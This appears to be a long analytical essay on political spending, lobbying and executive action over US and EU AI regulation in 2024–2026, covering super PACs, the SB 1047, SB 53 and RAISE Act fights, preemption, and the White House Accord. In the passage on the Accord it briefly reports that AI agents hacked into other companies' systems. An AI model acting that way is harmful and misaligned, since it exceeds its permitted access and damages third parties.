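In this table, a candidate's party predicts the result much better than the source of the money. Republicans lost eight of the nine races, whether industry donors or safety donors had supported them. The committees that did well in November had mostly spent against Republicans. Democrats won control of Congress in the same election (Chow 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*), so many of these candidates might have lost whatever anyone spent on them.

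Public First's own candidate in Alabama also lost, so the group overstated the results when it called them "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Chow argues that anger about data centres helped some Democrats win, so part of the national swing may have been about AI. But voters' anger would be weak evidence of what either network's spending achieved.

The same caution applies to the 2024 election. Fairshake took credit for Brown's defeat in Ohio that year, when Donald Trump won the presidency and Republicans took control of the Senate. In 2026, a much better year for Democrats, Fairshake spent heavily against Brown in Ohio, and he won. The simplest explanation is that the national mood mattered more than Fairshake both times. Its money could still have moved the vote by a point or two in each election without changing who won.

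### How to win 92% of the time

A Fairshake spokesman told an industry newsletter that the network had backed winners in 86 of the 93 races it spent in, or about 92%. White (2026) separated the races by how close they were in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the clear or likely favourite, and 10 of the 18 competitive races. About half of the $154.5 million it spent backed losing candidates.

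If the money had no effect and each of the 18 competitive races was a coin toss, Fairshake would still win all 74 safe races and about nine of the others. That is 83 of 92 races, or 90%. White's figures add up to 84 wins. A network could raise its win rate by giving small sums to more candidates who are certain to win, without influencing any election.

Two donors who disagree can claim the same win. Leading the Future pledged $5 million to support Byron Donalds, the Republican frontrunner for governor of Florida, because it regarded him as an ally. Public First also ran advertisements for Donalds, citing his apparent opposition to preemption. A tally of wins and losses would count his race the same way for both networks, although preemption is one of their main disagreements.

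A low win rate in close races can also mislead. Donors often spend most when their candidate is behind, so they should expect to lose many of these races even if the money helps. If spending raised a candidate's chance of winning from 20% to 25% in each of 12 races, the expected number of wins would rise from 2.4 to 3. That difference is too small to detect in one election, but it might be worth the cost if the seats matter enough. White's finding that the side backed by crypto and AI groups lost nine of the 12 races is therefore weak evidence that the groups' money did nothing.

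Primaries are a better place to look for an effect because national swings between the parties matter less and voters know less about the candidates. Crypto groups put $48.5 million into competitive primaries and runoffs, and $30.8 million of it backed winners. That is better than their record in close general elections, and it fits the research showing that advertising works best for little-known candidates. But donors may have picked stronger candidates, so this record doesn't show that the spending caused the wins. Leading the Future's American Mission spent about $372,000 airing one advertisement for Chris Gober in a Texas primary. According to The Texas Tribune (2026), the advertisement called Gober a "MAGA warrior" and didn't explicitly mention AI. Gober won the nomination, but the result alone can't show how many votes the advertisement gained him.

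### Politicians who were never attacked

Adam Kovacevich of the technology trade group Chamber of Progress told Rogelberg that super PACs are partly "sending a signal to other politicians". Leading the Future wants legislators to know that they will become a target if they write an AI law without the industry's input, and Public First wants them to know that it will defend them. Election results would not show whether either message influenced legislators, because a legislator who decides against sponsoring a bill leaves no record of having considered it.

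Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 legislators were considering leading a push for strict AI rules, and that the attack on Bores persuaded five of them to stay quiet. Leading the Future would have paid about $1.6 million per legislator deterred, which would have been a good deal for the group even if Bores had won.

Some evidence suggests that the attack did not frighten politicians much. Lasher promised to regulate AI on the night of the primary. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah whom the White House had pressed to drop an AI transparency bill, criticised AI super PACs during a state Senate campaign and won. But both of them spoke up, so their cases don't show how many other politicians stayed quiet. Voters may also protect politicians who speak up less than the polls on regulation suggest. Rogelberg cites a survey by Blue Rose Research in which AI had grown in importance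 more than any other issue but still ranked only 29th out of 39.

It is just as important whether other politicians expect the same protection as Bores. Public First had spent 56% of its election money on that one race by late October. It could not do the same for ten candidates, and Leading the Future knows that. Leading the Future would also struggle to attack many more people on that scale without new donations. It spent $8.2 million on negative campaigning against Democrats over the whole cycle, practically all of it against Bores, and ended with just over $20 million. Kovacevich finds it hard to imagine another fight like this one. Without one, each side's threat or promise would remain untested for most legislators.

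### Friends in safe seats

Spending on candidates who are certain to win is unlikely to change an election, but it may help donors gain access to them afterwards, as Kalla and Broockman's experiment on meetings suggests. Leading the Future spent around $1 million each on two Democratic congressmen in New York, Ritchie Torres and Joseph Morelle. Overall, it spent more supporting Republicans ($18.8 million) than Democrats ($10.6 million), which looks less useful now that Democrats have won Congress.

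Direct donations followed a similar pattern. In races where AI super PACs had spent nothing, Citation Needed's *Elections* lists about $109,000 from AI companies and executives for Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, and about $104,000 for Hakeem Jeffries, the leader of the House Democrats. Both had safe seats. A donor who gives to both has supported whichever of them runs the House. The combined $213,000 is about a fortieth of what Leading the Future spent against Bores.

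## What has lobbying achieved in fights over AI laws?

Since 2024, lobbyists for the AI industry have fought over major bills in California, New York, Washington and Brussels. One bill failed, two became weaker laws, and the European Union postponed part of its AI Act. But what many of the lobbyists' clients want most is a law that overrides state AI rules, and Congress has repeatedly failed to pass one.

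### How much lobbying there is

More than a quarter of federal lobbyists now work on AI at least some of the time. For the Public Citizen report *Generative Influence*, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) searched disclosure forms for mentions of AI, data centres and autonomous vehicles. They found 3,570 lobbyists in 2025, up from 1,332 in 2022, and more than 1,000 clients, up from just over 300. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most lobbyists (91), followed by Microsoft (63) and Meta (55). Companies and their trade groups did 82% of the hiring, counting each lobbyist once per client. The other 18% includes unions and universities, so AI safety groups have a much smaller share.

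These counts of AI lobbyists are a better measure of how many organisations care about AI than of pressure against regulation. Walmart, Netflix and the American Hospital Association are among the largest employers of AI lobbyists. A lobbyist who mentioned AI once all year also counts as much as one who worked only on AI.

The money is even harder to measure, because disclosure forms don't divide a fee between subjects. *Feeling the Elephant*, by cainhillier, describes a firm that Microsoft paid $60,000 in late 2024 to lobby on AI, cloud computing, privacy, government surveillance and other subjects. AI may have taken up most of the firm's meetings or barely come up. Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (2025) found that outside lobbying firms earned almost $92 million from AI-related work in the first nine months of 2025, but that figure includes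 fees for other subjects on the same forms. Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026) puts AI lobbying for all of 2025 at a record $130 million.

Company totals also include lobbying on issues other than AI. According to Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026), 11 large technology companies and their main trade associations spent $41.8 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, 10% more than a year earlier. Gold (2026) reports in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* that Meta spent the most in the second quarter and again in the third, when it spent $5.9 million. Some of that money went to lobbying on social media and child safety.

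The totals for companies that mainly sell AI models or chips are a better guide, and they are rising much faster. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, and more than OpenAI, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

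Safety groups spend far less. Legis1 (2026), a company that sells data on Congress, puts lobbying by Americans for Responsible Innovation at $2.81 million since April 2024. Meta spent about twice that in a single quarter. The smaller Center for AI Policy had a team of three and spent $74,165 in the second quarter of 2025, Legis1 reports. Anthropic outspends both and lobbies for AI safety standards, but also on export controls and cybersecurity.

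### California's SB 1047

In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill to make developers of the largest AI models take precautions against catastrophe. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down, and hire an outside auditor every year.

AI safety groups sponsored the bill. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, and OpenAI argued that such rules should come from Congress. Anthropic proposed amendments to legislators, and in August a committee adopted many of them. The new version no longer created a state agency for frontier models, and it limited the attorney general's power to sue developers before harm occurred. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Anthropic's letter cost almost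 nothing to send, but it came from a company that knew how the rules would work in practice and whose support the bill's backers could use.

Both chambers passed the bill by wide margins. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings.

By that stage the opponents needed to persuade only Governor Newsom. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California had also told him they wanted a veto, and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, had publicly criticised the bill. Because most of the leading AI companies are based in California, Newsom would have worried about driving them away even if they had never hired a lobbyist.

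### The Senate removes the moratorium

In May 2025 the US House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of the Republicans' tax and spending bill. Large technology companies and Andreessen Horowitz lobbied for the ban, and Anthropic opposed it. Its supporters chose that bill because special budget rules allowed it to pass the Senate with a simple majority instead of 60 votes. Those rules allow only provisions that affect the budget, so senators rewrote the ban as a condition on federal money for broadband.

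The bill passed the House 215–214. Republican representative Marjorie Taylor Greene later said she had voted for it without knowing the ban was in it and would otherwise have voted no.

Forty state attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress against the proposed ban on state AI laws, as did 17 Republican governors. Child-safety groups warned that it would stop states from protecting children from chatbots. Senator Marsha Blackburn, who wanted to save a Tennessee law that protects musicians from AI copies of their voices, negotiated a five-year version with Ted Cruz, the ban's main backer in the Senate. That version exempted child-safety laws and laws like Tennessee's, but only if they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Critics said companies could use that phrase to challenge almost any law, and Blackburn abandoned the deal about a day after announcing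 it.

On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban. The margin exaggerates the opposition, since Cruz also voted to remove the ban once its defeat was certain. But supporters could have kept the ban with Republican votes alone, and Bloomberg Government attributes its defeat to objections from Senate Republicans.

### SB 53

Newsom signed SB 53, a successor to SB 1047, exactly a year after he vetoed the earlier bill. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It doesn't require developers to be able to shut a model down. An earlier draft required outside audits, but legislators removed that requirement shortly before the final vote.

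The new law's penalties are much lighter. SB 1047 would have allowed fines of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train a model, or $100 million if that computing power cost $1 billion. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation.

Technology trade groups also opposed SB 53, but the largest developers fought it less than they had fought SB 1047, and Anthropic endorsed it. The industry's lobbying in 2024 may not fully explain the year's delay and the weaker law, because Newsom had also asked a group of experts what California should do instead. Their June 2025 report recommended much of what ended up in SB 53, including publication, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. The report also supported outside checks on companies' safety claims, so lobbying seems a more likely explanation for the loss of the audits than for the other changes.

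### New York rewrites the RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The bill also barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass deaths.

Technology trade groups and investors then lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul for six months. In New York, a governor can agree to sign a bill on condition that legislators amend it afterwards, and the two sides usually negotiate the amendments in private. Hochul signed in December 2025, after legislators agreed to cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million and drop the ban on risky releases. The law still gives companies only 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

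These changes brought the law closer to SB 53, and Leading the Future now supports it. According to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026), Leading the Future opposed Alex Bores largely because he had pushed for the stronger version. The industry had therefore won most of its argument over the text before the spending against Bores began. Two of the largest states now have similar rules, which weakens the industry's complaint about a patchwork of state laws.

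### Preemption after the 99–1 vote

Republican leaders tried again within months. They considered adding a ban on state AI laws to the annual defence bill, but gave up in December 2025. Quartz notes that the ban had failed twice in five months. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws days later, but a future president could revoke it, so the industry still wants Congress to pass a law.

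By April 2026 the White House had given Congress a four-page framework for a national AI law. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) described it as more a list of priorities than a plan, and called overriding state laws "a distant goal". A House bill, the American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act, would have paused state AI laws while creating national rules.

The disagreement is mostly about what Congress should put in place of the state laws. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, told CNBC in July that overriding them would be "the foundation of anything we do". Ted Lieu, a Democrat, said both parties disapproved of "preempting with nothing", and Brad Carson of Public First Action accepted that a comprehensive federal law could override state laws. A deal is therefore possible, but it needs 60 votes in the Senate, so Republicans would have to offer Democrats safeguards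 that some industry donors don't want. Congress had not passed a preemption law by early December 2026, a month before Democrats take control.

### The EU postpones its own rules

The European Union's AI Act takes effect in stages. Its requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply in August 2026. The requirements for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, were due to apply a year later. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked the European Commission for a two-year pause on these requirements and on the rules for general-purpose models.

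That November, the Commission proposed a delay as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the final version took effect on July 27, 2026. It moved the two deadlines to December 2027 and August 2028, delays of 16 and 12 months. Companies did not get the pause they wanted on the rules for general-purpose models, which had already begun to apply in August 2025. Legislators also used the amendments to ban apps that make fake nude images of real people.

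Companies had a good argument for the delay because the technical standards that would tell them how to comply were late. Keeping the original date would have meant enforcing rules that few of them knew how to meet. The delay mainly benefits manufacturers, banks and employers that build or use high-risk systems, rather than the leading AI developers.

### Winning by blocking

| Fight | What most of the industry wanted | Result |
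|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024) | No law | Governor vetoed it |
| Moratorium (July 2025) | A ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws | Senate removed it, 99–1 |
| SB 53 (2025) | No state law, or a light one | Became law, much lighter than SB 1047 |
| RAISE Act (2025) | No state law, or a light one | Became law after the governor negotiated weaker terms |
| Federal preemption (late 2025 to December 2026) | National rules instead of state laws | Congress did not pass it |
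| Digital Omnibus (2026) | A two-year pause | 12 to 16 months for high-risk systems, no pause for general-purpose models |

Money alone cannot explain why the industry won some preemption fights and lost others, because it almost certainly had more money than its opponents in all six. These fights fit poorly with the Campaign Legal Center's argument that when an industry dominates the debate over its own rules, companies tend to get the policies they "bought and paid for".

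Whether the industry was defending existing policy or trying to change it explains more. Baumgartner and colleagues found that defenders of existing policy usually win, and on AI they have won in Congress regardless of who they were. In December 2025 Republican leaders left preemption out of the defence bill, a defeat for much of the industry and a win for the safety groups that opposed it. Bloomberg Government reports that lawmakers also dropped limits on selling AI chips to China from the same bill, a victory for Nvidia and a defeat for the safety groups that wanted the limits. The Alliance for Secure AI Action, a safety group with three lobbyists, had listed both the defence bill and separate chip bills in its *Lobbying Report* (2026).

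The Digital Omnibus is the exception, because companies asked for a new law and largely got it. It helped that the Commission proposed the law. In Baumgartner and colleagues' study, pressure from the White House similarly made change much more likely. A deadline also helped. If legislators had done nothing, the high-risk rules would have applied in August 2026 without finished standards, so delaying them was, unusually, the cautious choice.

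### Did lobbyists do better out of sight?

Research on salience suggests that business wins more often on technical details that voters don't notice. The changes to these AI bills mostly support this. Committee amendments narrowed SB 1047, late edits removed the audits from SB 53, and private talks cut the fines in the RAISE Act. Few voters would have heard of these changes. The moratorium passed the House while at least one member didn't know it existed, then failed in the Senate after it had become widely known.

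Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of technology companies, says Meta worked behind the scenes during negotiations over the Kids Online Safety Act in 2026 to add wording that would have given the industry immunity from child-safety and privacy claims. If its account is right, the wording could have ended thousands of lawsuits.

SB 1047 fits this pattern less well. It was the most publicised AI bill in the country when Newsom vetoed it, and the industry got everything it had asked for. The industry got much less from SB 53, which attracted less attention. The moratorium also became more controversial among governors, attorneys general and campaigners than among ordinary voters. Many of those officials were defending their own power to make laws, so they had reason to object whether or not voters had heard of AI.

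Changes to a bill's text may matter more to a safety donor than the votes on it. A specialist who is present when legislators consider dropping an audit requirement might save it, and that costs far less than an election campaign. But the specialist needs something to bargain with. Anthropic could offer its support for SB 1047, and Hochul could threaten a veto. An advocacy group that already supports the bill has less to bargain with, unless it is willing to oppose a version it thinks is too weak.

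### What six fights cannot show

Lobbyists may have their largest effect on bills that nobody fights over in public. In 2024, lawmakers and lobbyists credited the industry's briefings and slide presentations with the lack of movement on AI bills in Congress, according to ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*. This is weak evidence, because lobbyists have an interest in sounding effective and most bills fail anyway. Members of the current Congress had introduced at least 99 AI bills by October 2026, according to POGO, and nearly all of them would probably have failed without lobbying.

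The six fights are also linked, so they provide fewer than six independent tests of what lobbying can do. Wiener wrote SB 53 in response to the veto of SB 1047, Hochul used SB 53 as the model for changing the RAISE Act, and the spread of state laws is the main reason the industry wants preemption. If Newsom had signed SB 1047, all the later fights might have gone differently.

AI companies also took different sides. POGO quotes Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, as saying that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Most of it may be, but Anthropic lobbied against the moratorium and for SB 53, and in April 2026 it and OpenAI were backing opposing bills in Illinois, according to Fortune (2026). When a bill passes with one large developer in favour and another against, a simple comparison of spending and results would count it as both a win and a loss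 for lobbying.

State laws could eventually provide better evidence of what lobbying achieves. According to Legis1, 38 states passed AI laws in 2025. Researchers could compare how similar bills changed between their first and final drafts in states where companies lobbied heavily and states where they lobbied little. This would reveal clauses that were dropped without a public fight, though lobbying's effect would still be hard to isolate because companies lobby hardest where they expect a strict law.

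## What can money reach when the executive and security agencies decide?

President Trump and his officials made many of the federal government's main AI decisions of 2026 under powers they already had. As a result, those decisions left much less of a public record than the fights over AI laws, which produced amendments, vetoes and votes. Lobbying Congress does little to change such decisions, and a donor may not know that one is coming.

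### Why fast progress may favour the president

Congress works slowly and mostly in public, which is a bigger handicap when AI improves within months. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes a case where speed and secrecy both mattered. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause the work, though it is unclear whether all of them did. The talks began in the summer of 2026 and stayed secret for months. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the research, so a public hearing might have made the problem worse.

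Presidents can often act under old laws too. Congress has let them control exports, decide which suppliers the government uses and, through the Defense Production Act of 1950, make companies put national defence orders first. They can apply these powers to new technology without another vote in Congress.

Presidents gain an advantage by acting alone, as the political scientist William Howell explained in *Power without Persuasion* (2003). An order changes policy at once. Congress can reverse it with a law, but the president can veto that law, so opponents usually need two-thirds of both chambers. Once the order is in force, the president also has the advantage that Baumgartner and colleagues found for defenders of existing policy. Howell also found that presidents issue fewer major orders when the other party controls Congress, which suggests that Trump may issue fewer after Democrats take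 over in January 2027.

The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule go further in *The Executive Unbound* (2010). They argue that legislators lack the information and speed to manage a crisis, so they hand power to the executive, and judges then defer to it. September 11 and the 2008 financial crisis are their main examples. In their view, politics still restrains presidents, especially the need to stay popular and credible. If they are right, a safety donor should spend less on members of Congress and more on public opinion.

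Critics think this exaggerates the president's freedom. Saikrishna Prakash and Michael Ramsey replied in *The Goldilocks Executive* (2012) that presidents still depend on Congress for money and authority, and that they obey laws and court rulings they dislike. Kenneth Lowande argued in *False Front* (2024) that many executive actions let a president look busy but achieve little. The AI decisions since December 2025 partly support each of these views.

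### What the executive decided, and what it could not

| Executive action | What it relied on | What others still decided |
|---|---|---|
| Order against state AI laws (December 2025) | Lawsuits and conditions on federal grants | State laws stay in force unless a court or Congress overrides them |
| Designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk (February–March 2026) | Two laws on government purchasing | One court rejected it and another upheld a parallel version |
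| White House Accord (September 2026) | The companies' consent | Only Congress could give its promises the force of a federal law |
| AI task force (October 2026) | The president's control over senior officials | Congress controls the agencies' budgets |
| Rule on Chinese access to AI chips (November 2026) | Existing export-control law | Congress could tighten or loosen it |
| Request to pause cryptography research (2026) | The companies' cooperation | The companies could refuse |

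Trump signed the order against state AI laws after preemption had failed in Congress, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation*. Howell expects presidents to act alone in such situations. Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court. Route Fifty's *Trump signs order targeting ‘cumbersome’ state AI regulation* (2025) adds that the administration planned to restrict broadband grants to states whose laws it objected to. But an order cannot repeal a state law. ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025), a note for the law firm's clients, told companies that state AI laws remained enforceable. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later the same month.

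The executive did much more damage to Anthropic, at least at first. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Defense Department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On February 24 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. When it didn't, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that defence contractors could no longer do business with it. Officials also designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier on security grounds. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) reports that the government had never applied that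 label to an American company before.

Anthropic sued on March 9, and a judge in California blocked part of the government's action 17 days later. In August the same court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism. But the Pentagon had issued two designations under different laws, so the company needed two lawsuits, as Anthropic (2026) explained in an appeal brief. It lost the other lawsuit 2–1 in a federal appeals court in Washington. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems, according to Huamani (2026) in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favour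 in three major cases since 2018.

The White House Accord fits Lowande's argument better. On September 29, six AI companies signed the one-page pact, which calls for "four layers of controls and auditing" (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump called it "morally binding", which means nobody can enforce it. David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, treated it as an achievement, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start".

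The pact has since become more specific. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. The White House got the companies to promise the kind of outside audits that California's legislators had dropped from SB 53. But a company that chooses and pays its own auditor may get an easy audit, and nobody has announced a penalty for missing the deadline.

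The task force behind these deadlines shows how far decisions have moved towards security officials. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, lead it (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The vice president and the treasury secretary are also members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). It had a formal charter within two weeks (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). VandeHei thinks Trump almost certainly chose Clayton partly because Clayton oversees the NSA, which already reviews unreleased models more closely than the public knew. The administration has rejected or pulled back several of these models.

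A safety donor might welcome these reviews but has no way to check them. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and other advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the confidential framework for reviewing frontier models (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Without the text, they could not argue over its wording as they had with SB 53.

Congress may be deferring to the president even where it could act first. In November the Commerce Department began requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The department used an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency has dealt with public comments. The Washington Sun reported in December that some members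 of Congress wanted stricter controls in the defence bill but were seeking Trump's approval first.

### Gifts to the president's committees

Two kinds of committee close to a president can take gifts far above the $3,500 limit on donations to a candidate. An inaugural committee, which pays for the celebrations when a president takes office, raises money after the election, so its donors already know who won. OpenAI's Sam Altman gave $1 million to Trump's inaugural committee in late 2024, according to Futurism's *Agnus Amodei*. A super PAC aligned with the president can take gifts at any time. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Greg and Anna Brockman gave $25 million in 2025 to one called MAGA Inc., separate from their $25 million for Leading the Future.

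Amodei thought the gifts mattered. In a memo that leaked in March, he listed "that we haven’t donated to Trump" among the reasons the administration disliked Anthropic, according to The Daily Beast. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the breakdown in Anthropic's talks, but it had also accepted the "any lawful use" wording that Anthropic refused, which could explain the different outcomes without any donation. Amodei later apologised for the memo's tone and said it did not reflect his "careful or considered views" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’*). The California court found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, which is a different explanation from the lack of donations.

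The gifts may have bought goodwill, but they were not required for access. Brockman and Amodei both attended the White House meeting on September 29, and their companies signed the same pact. Public pressure explains the pact at least as well as donations do, as Posner and Vermeule would expect. The pact came five weeks before the midterms, after OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

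A safety donor could legally make the same gifts, but they look like poor value. A $1 million gift to MAGA Inc. would be 4% of the Brockmans' gift, so it might get little notice. The committee would spend it on helping the president's allies regardless of their views on AI, and the donor may object to the rest of their agenda. Trump also cannot run again, which limits how long any gratitude would be useful, though much of what donors want to influence may be over before the next inauguration in January 2029.

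### Meetings and lawsuits

Lobbying an agency costs less than building a relationship with a president, and there is better evidence about what it achieves. Before an agency publishes a major rule, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) usually reviews the draft, and outside groups can ask for a meeting to discuss it. *Influence and the Administrative Process* (Haeder and Yackee, 2015) studied more than 1,500 rules that went through OMB review and found that lobbying was associated with changes to the rules. Rules were also more likely to change when only business groups lobbied, but the study found no such pattern when only public interest groups did.

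The study cannot prove that the meetings caused the changes, since businesses may concentrate on rules that OMB already doubts. Still, a meeting takes little more than a specialist's time, and OMB publishes a list of the rules it is reviewing. The larger problem is that only one of the six actions in the table, the chip rule, was the kind of regulation OMB reviews. A group that wanted to change the Accord or the request to the NSA's contacts had no draft to comment on and no office obliged to hear it.

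Companies that supply the government get access to officials more easily than advocacy groups do. In December 2025, officials met representatives of 24 technology companies to coordinate on an order to bring AI into federal science agencies (Long, 2025, *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump's science directives*). The officials needed the companies' products to carry out the order. An advocacy group has nothing comparable to offer unless it has expertise the officials lack.

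Lawsuits are more open to outsiders, and the Anthropic case suggests they can be fast. The company got its first court order in 17 days and a full judgment in less than six months, which is less time than SB 1047 took to reach the governor's desk. But Anthropic could show that the government had harmed it directly. A safety group usually couldn't sue over a weak audit standard, because it would struggle to show that the standard had injured the group itself. Its donors can pay for supporting briefs, for help to states that lose broadband grants, or for requests under the Freedom of Information Act. That act exempts properly classified documents, so it is least useful for security agencies' decisions.

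Winning in court may also leave the policy unchanged. The California judge said the Pentagon could choose another AI supplier if it did so lawfully. Courts can limit how the executive uses a power, but they rarely order it to adopt a safety standard that no law requires.

### Supplying expertise and finding allies

VandeHei describes the NSA as the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the best models for dangerous abilities. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also evaluates models before release. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to give officials early access through the centre, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). If an agency receives more models than it can test properly, donors can help it increase its testing capacity.

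Donors can legally influence executive decisions by paying for staff who work in government. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets universities and some nonprofits lend staff to federal agencies, and the Horizon Institute for Public Service uses philanthropic funding to place technology fellows in government. These staff work for the agency and cannot take instructions from a donor, but they may write the first draft of a policy. Andrew Rudalevige's *By Executive Order* (2021) shows that many executive orders begin in the agencies, which then bargain over the text with the White House.

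This works less well inside the security agencies. Staff there need clearances, as do organisations that handle classified work. Anthropic's clearance took 18 months. A nonprofit that applied after a crisis would probably miss the decisions it wanted to help with, so a donor who expects the NSA to stay in charge has to pay for cleared specialists well before they are needed.

The Accord is easier to influence. Its minimum standards are due on January 31, which gave whoever writes them about two months from the announcement of the deadline. A safety group could offer them a finished audit standard that sets out what an auditor must see, who chooses the auditor and which findings go to the government. This kind of work is cheap and doesn't depend on anyone's gratitude.

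David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was the White House's special adviser for AI and crypto when Trump signed the order against state AI laws. The order gave whoever held that post a role in carrying it out, according to Tech Policy Press. Industry donors therefore had a sympathetic official in the White House, where the decision was made. Safety donors may have to work through people the administration already trusts. The new task force is supposed to consult public interest groups and religious organisations as well as AI companies, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). A church group worried about children using chatbots may get a better hearing from the task force than a group funded by Anthropic's staff.

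### Is influence cheaper when fewer people decide?

When fewer people make a decision, influencing it should be cheaper for anyone who can reach them. Changing a task force's audit standard may only require persuading one senior official and a few aides, while a federal AI law needs both chambers of Congress and the president. In the formula, having fewer decision-makers could raise both *P*, because the decision comes sooner, and *Δ*, because one good conversation has more effect.

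Share prices give some evidence that such access is valuable. After news broke in November 2008 that Timothy Geithner would be nominated as treasury secretary, shares in financial firms with prior connections to him rose about 12% more than expected over ten trading days (Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues, *The Value of Connections in Turbulent Times*, 2016). They fell when a tax problem threatened his nomination. Investors apparently expected personal ties to matter greatly when one official had wide discretion in a crisis. By contrast, Fowler, Garro and Spenkuch found no detectable gain for companies whose favoured candidates narrowly won an election.

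But the firms in that study already knew Geithner and hadn't bought their connections with donations. Money can pay for a dinner or a lobbyist who used to work for an official, but it cannot create years of shared work. Such ties also lose their value when the official leaves. *All the President's Friends* (Brown and Huang, 2020) found that companies whose executives had access to the Obama White House had lower stock returns after the 2016 election than similar companies without access. On the day of the Accord, Trump said a new official would soon take over White House AI policy, so donors who had spent a year getting to know the old team would have to build new relationships.

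Government contracts bring both access and risk for the same reason. Eight AI companies agreed in May 2026 to put their systems on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). Such work gives a company regular contact with officials whom safety groups never meet, but it also gives officials a way to punish the company. Anthropic had a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million, and Hegseth had praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" three days before the ban. An independent safety group has worse access but no contract to lose, so it can criticise the administration at less risk. Donors whose wealth is in Anthropic shares face both the poor access and the risk of punishment.

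Loyalty cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the government kept dealing with Anthropic. Officials were discussing uses of the Mythos model while fighting the company in court, and they invited Amodei to sign the Accord. Anthropic had knowledge that they needed. This favours spending on expertise over gifts to presidential committees, although a nonprofit with good evaluators will always be easier to ignore than a company with a frontier model.

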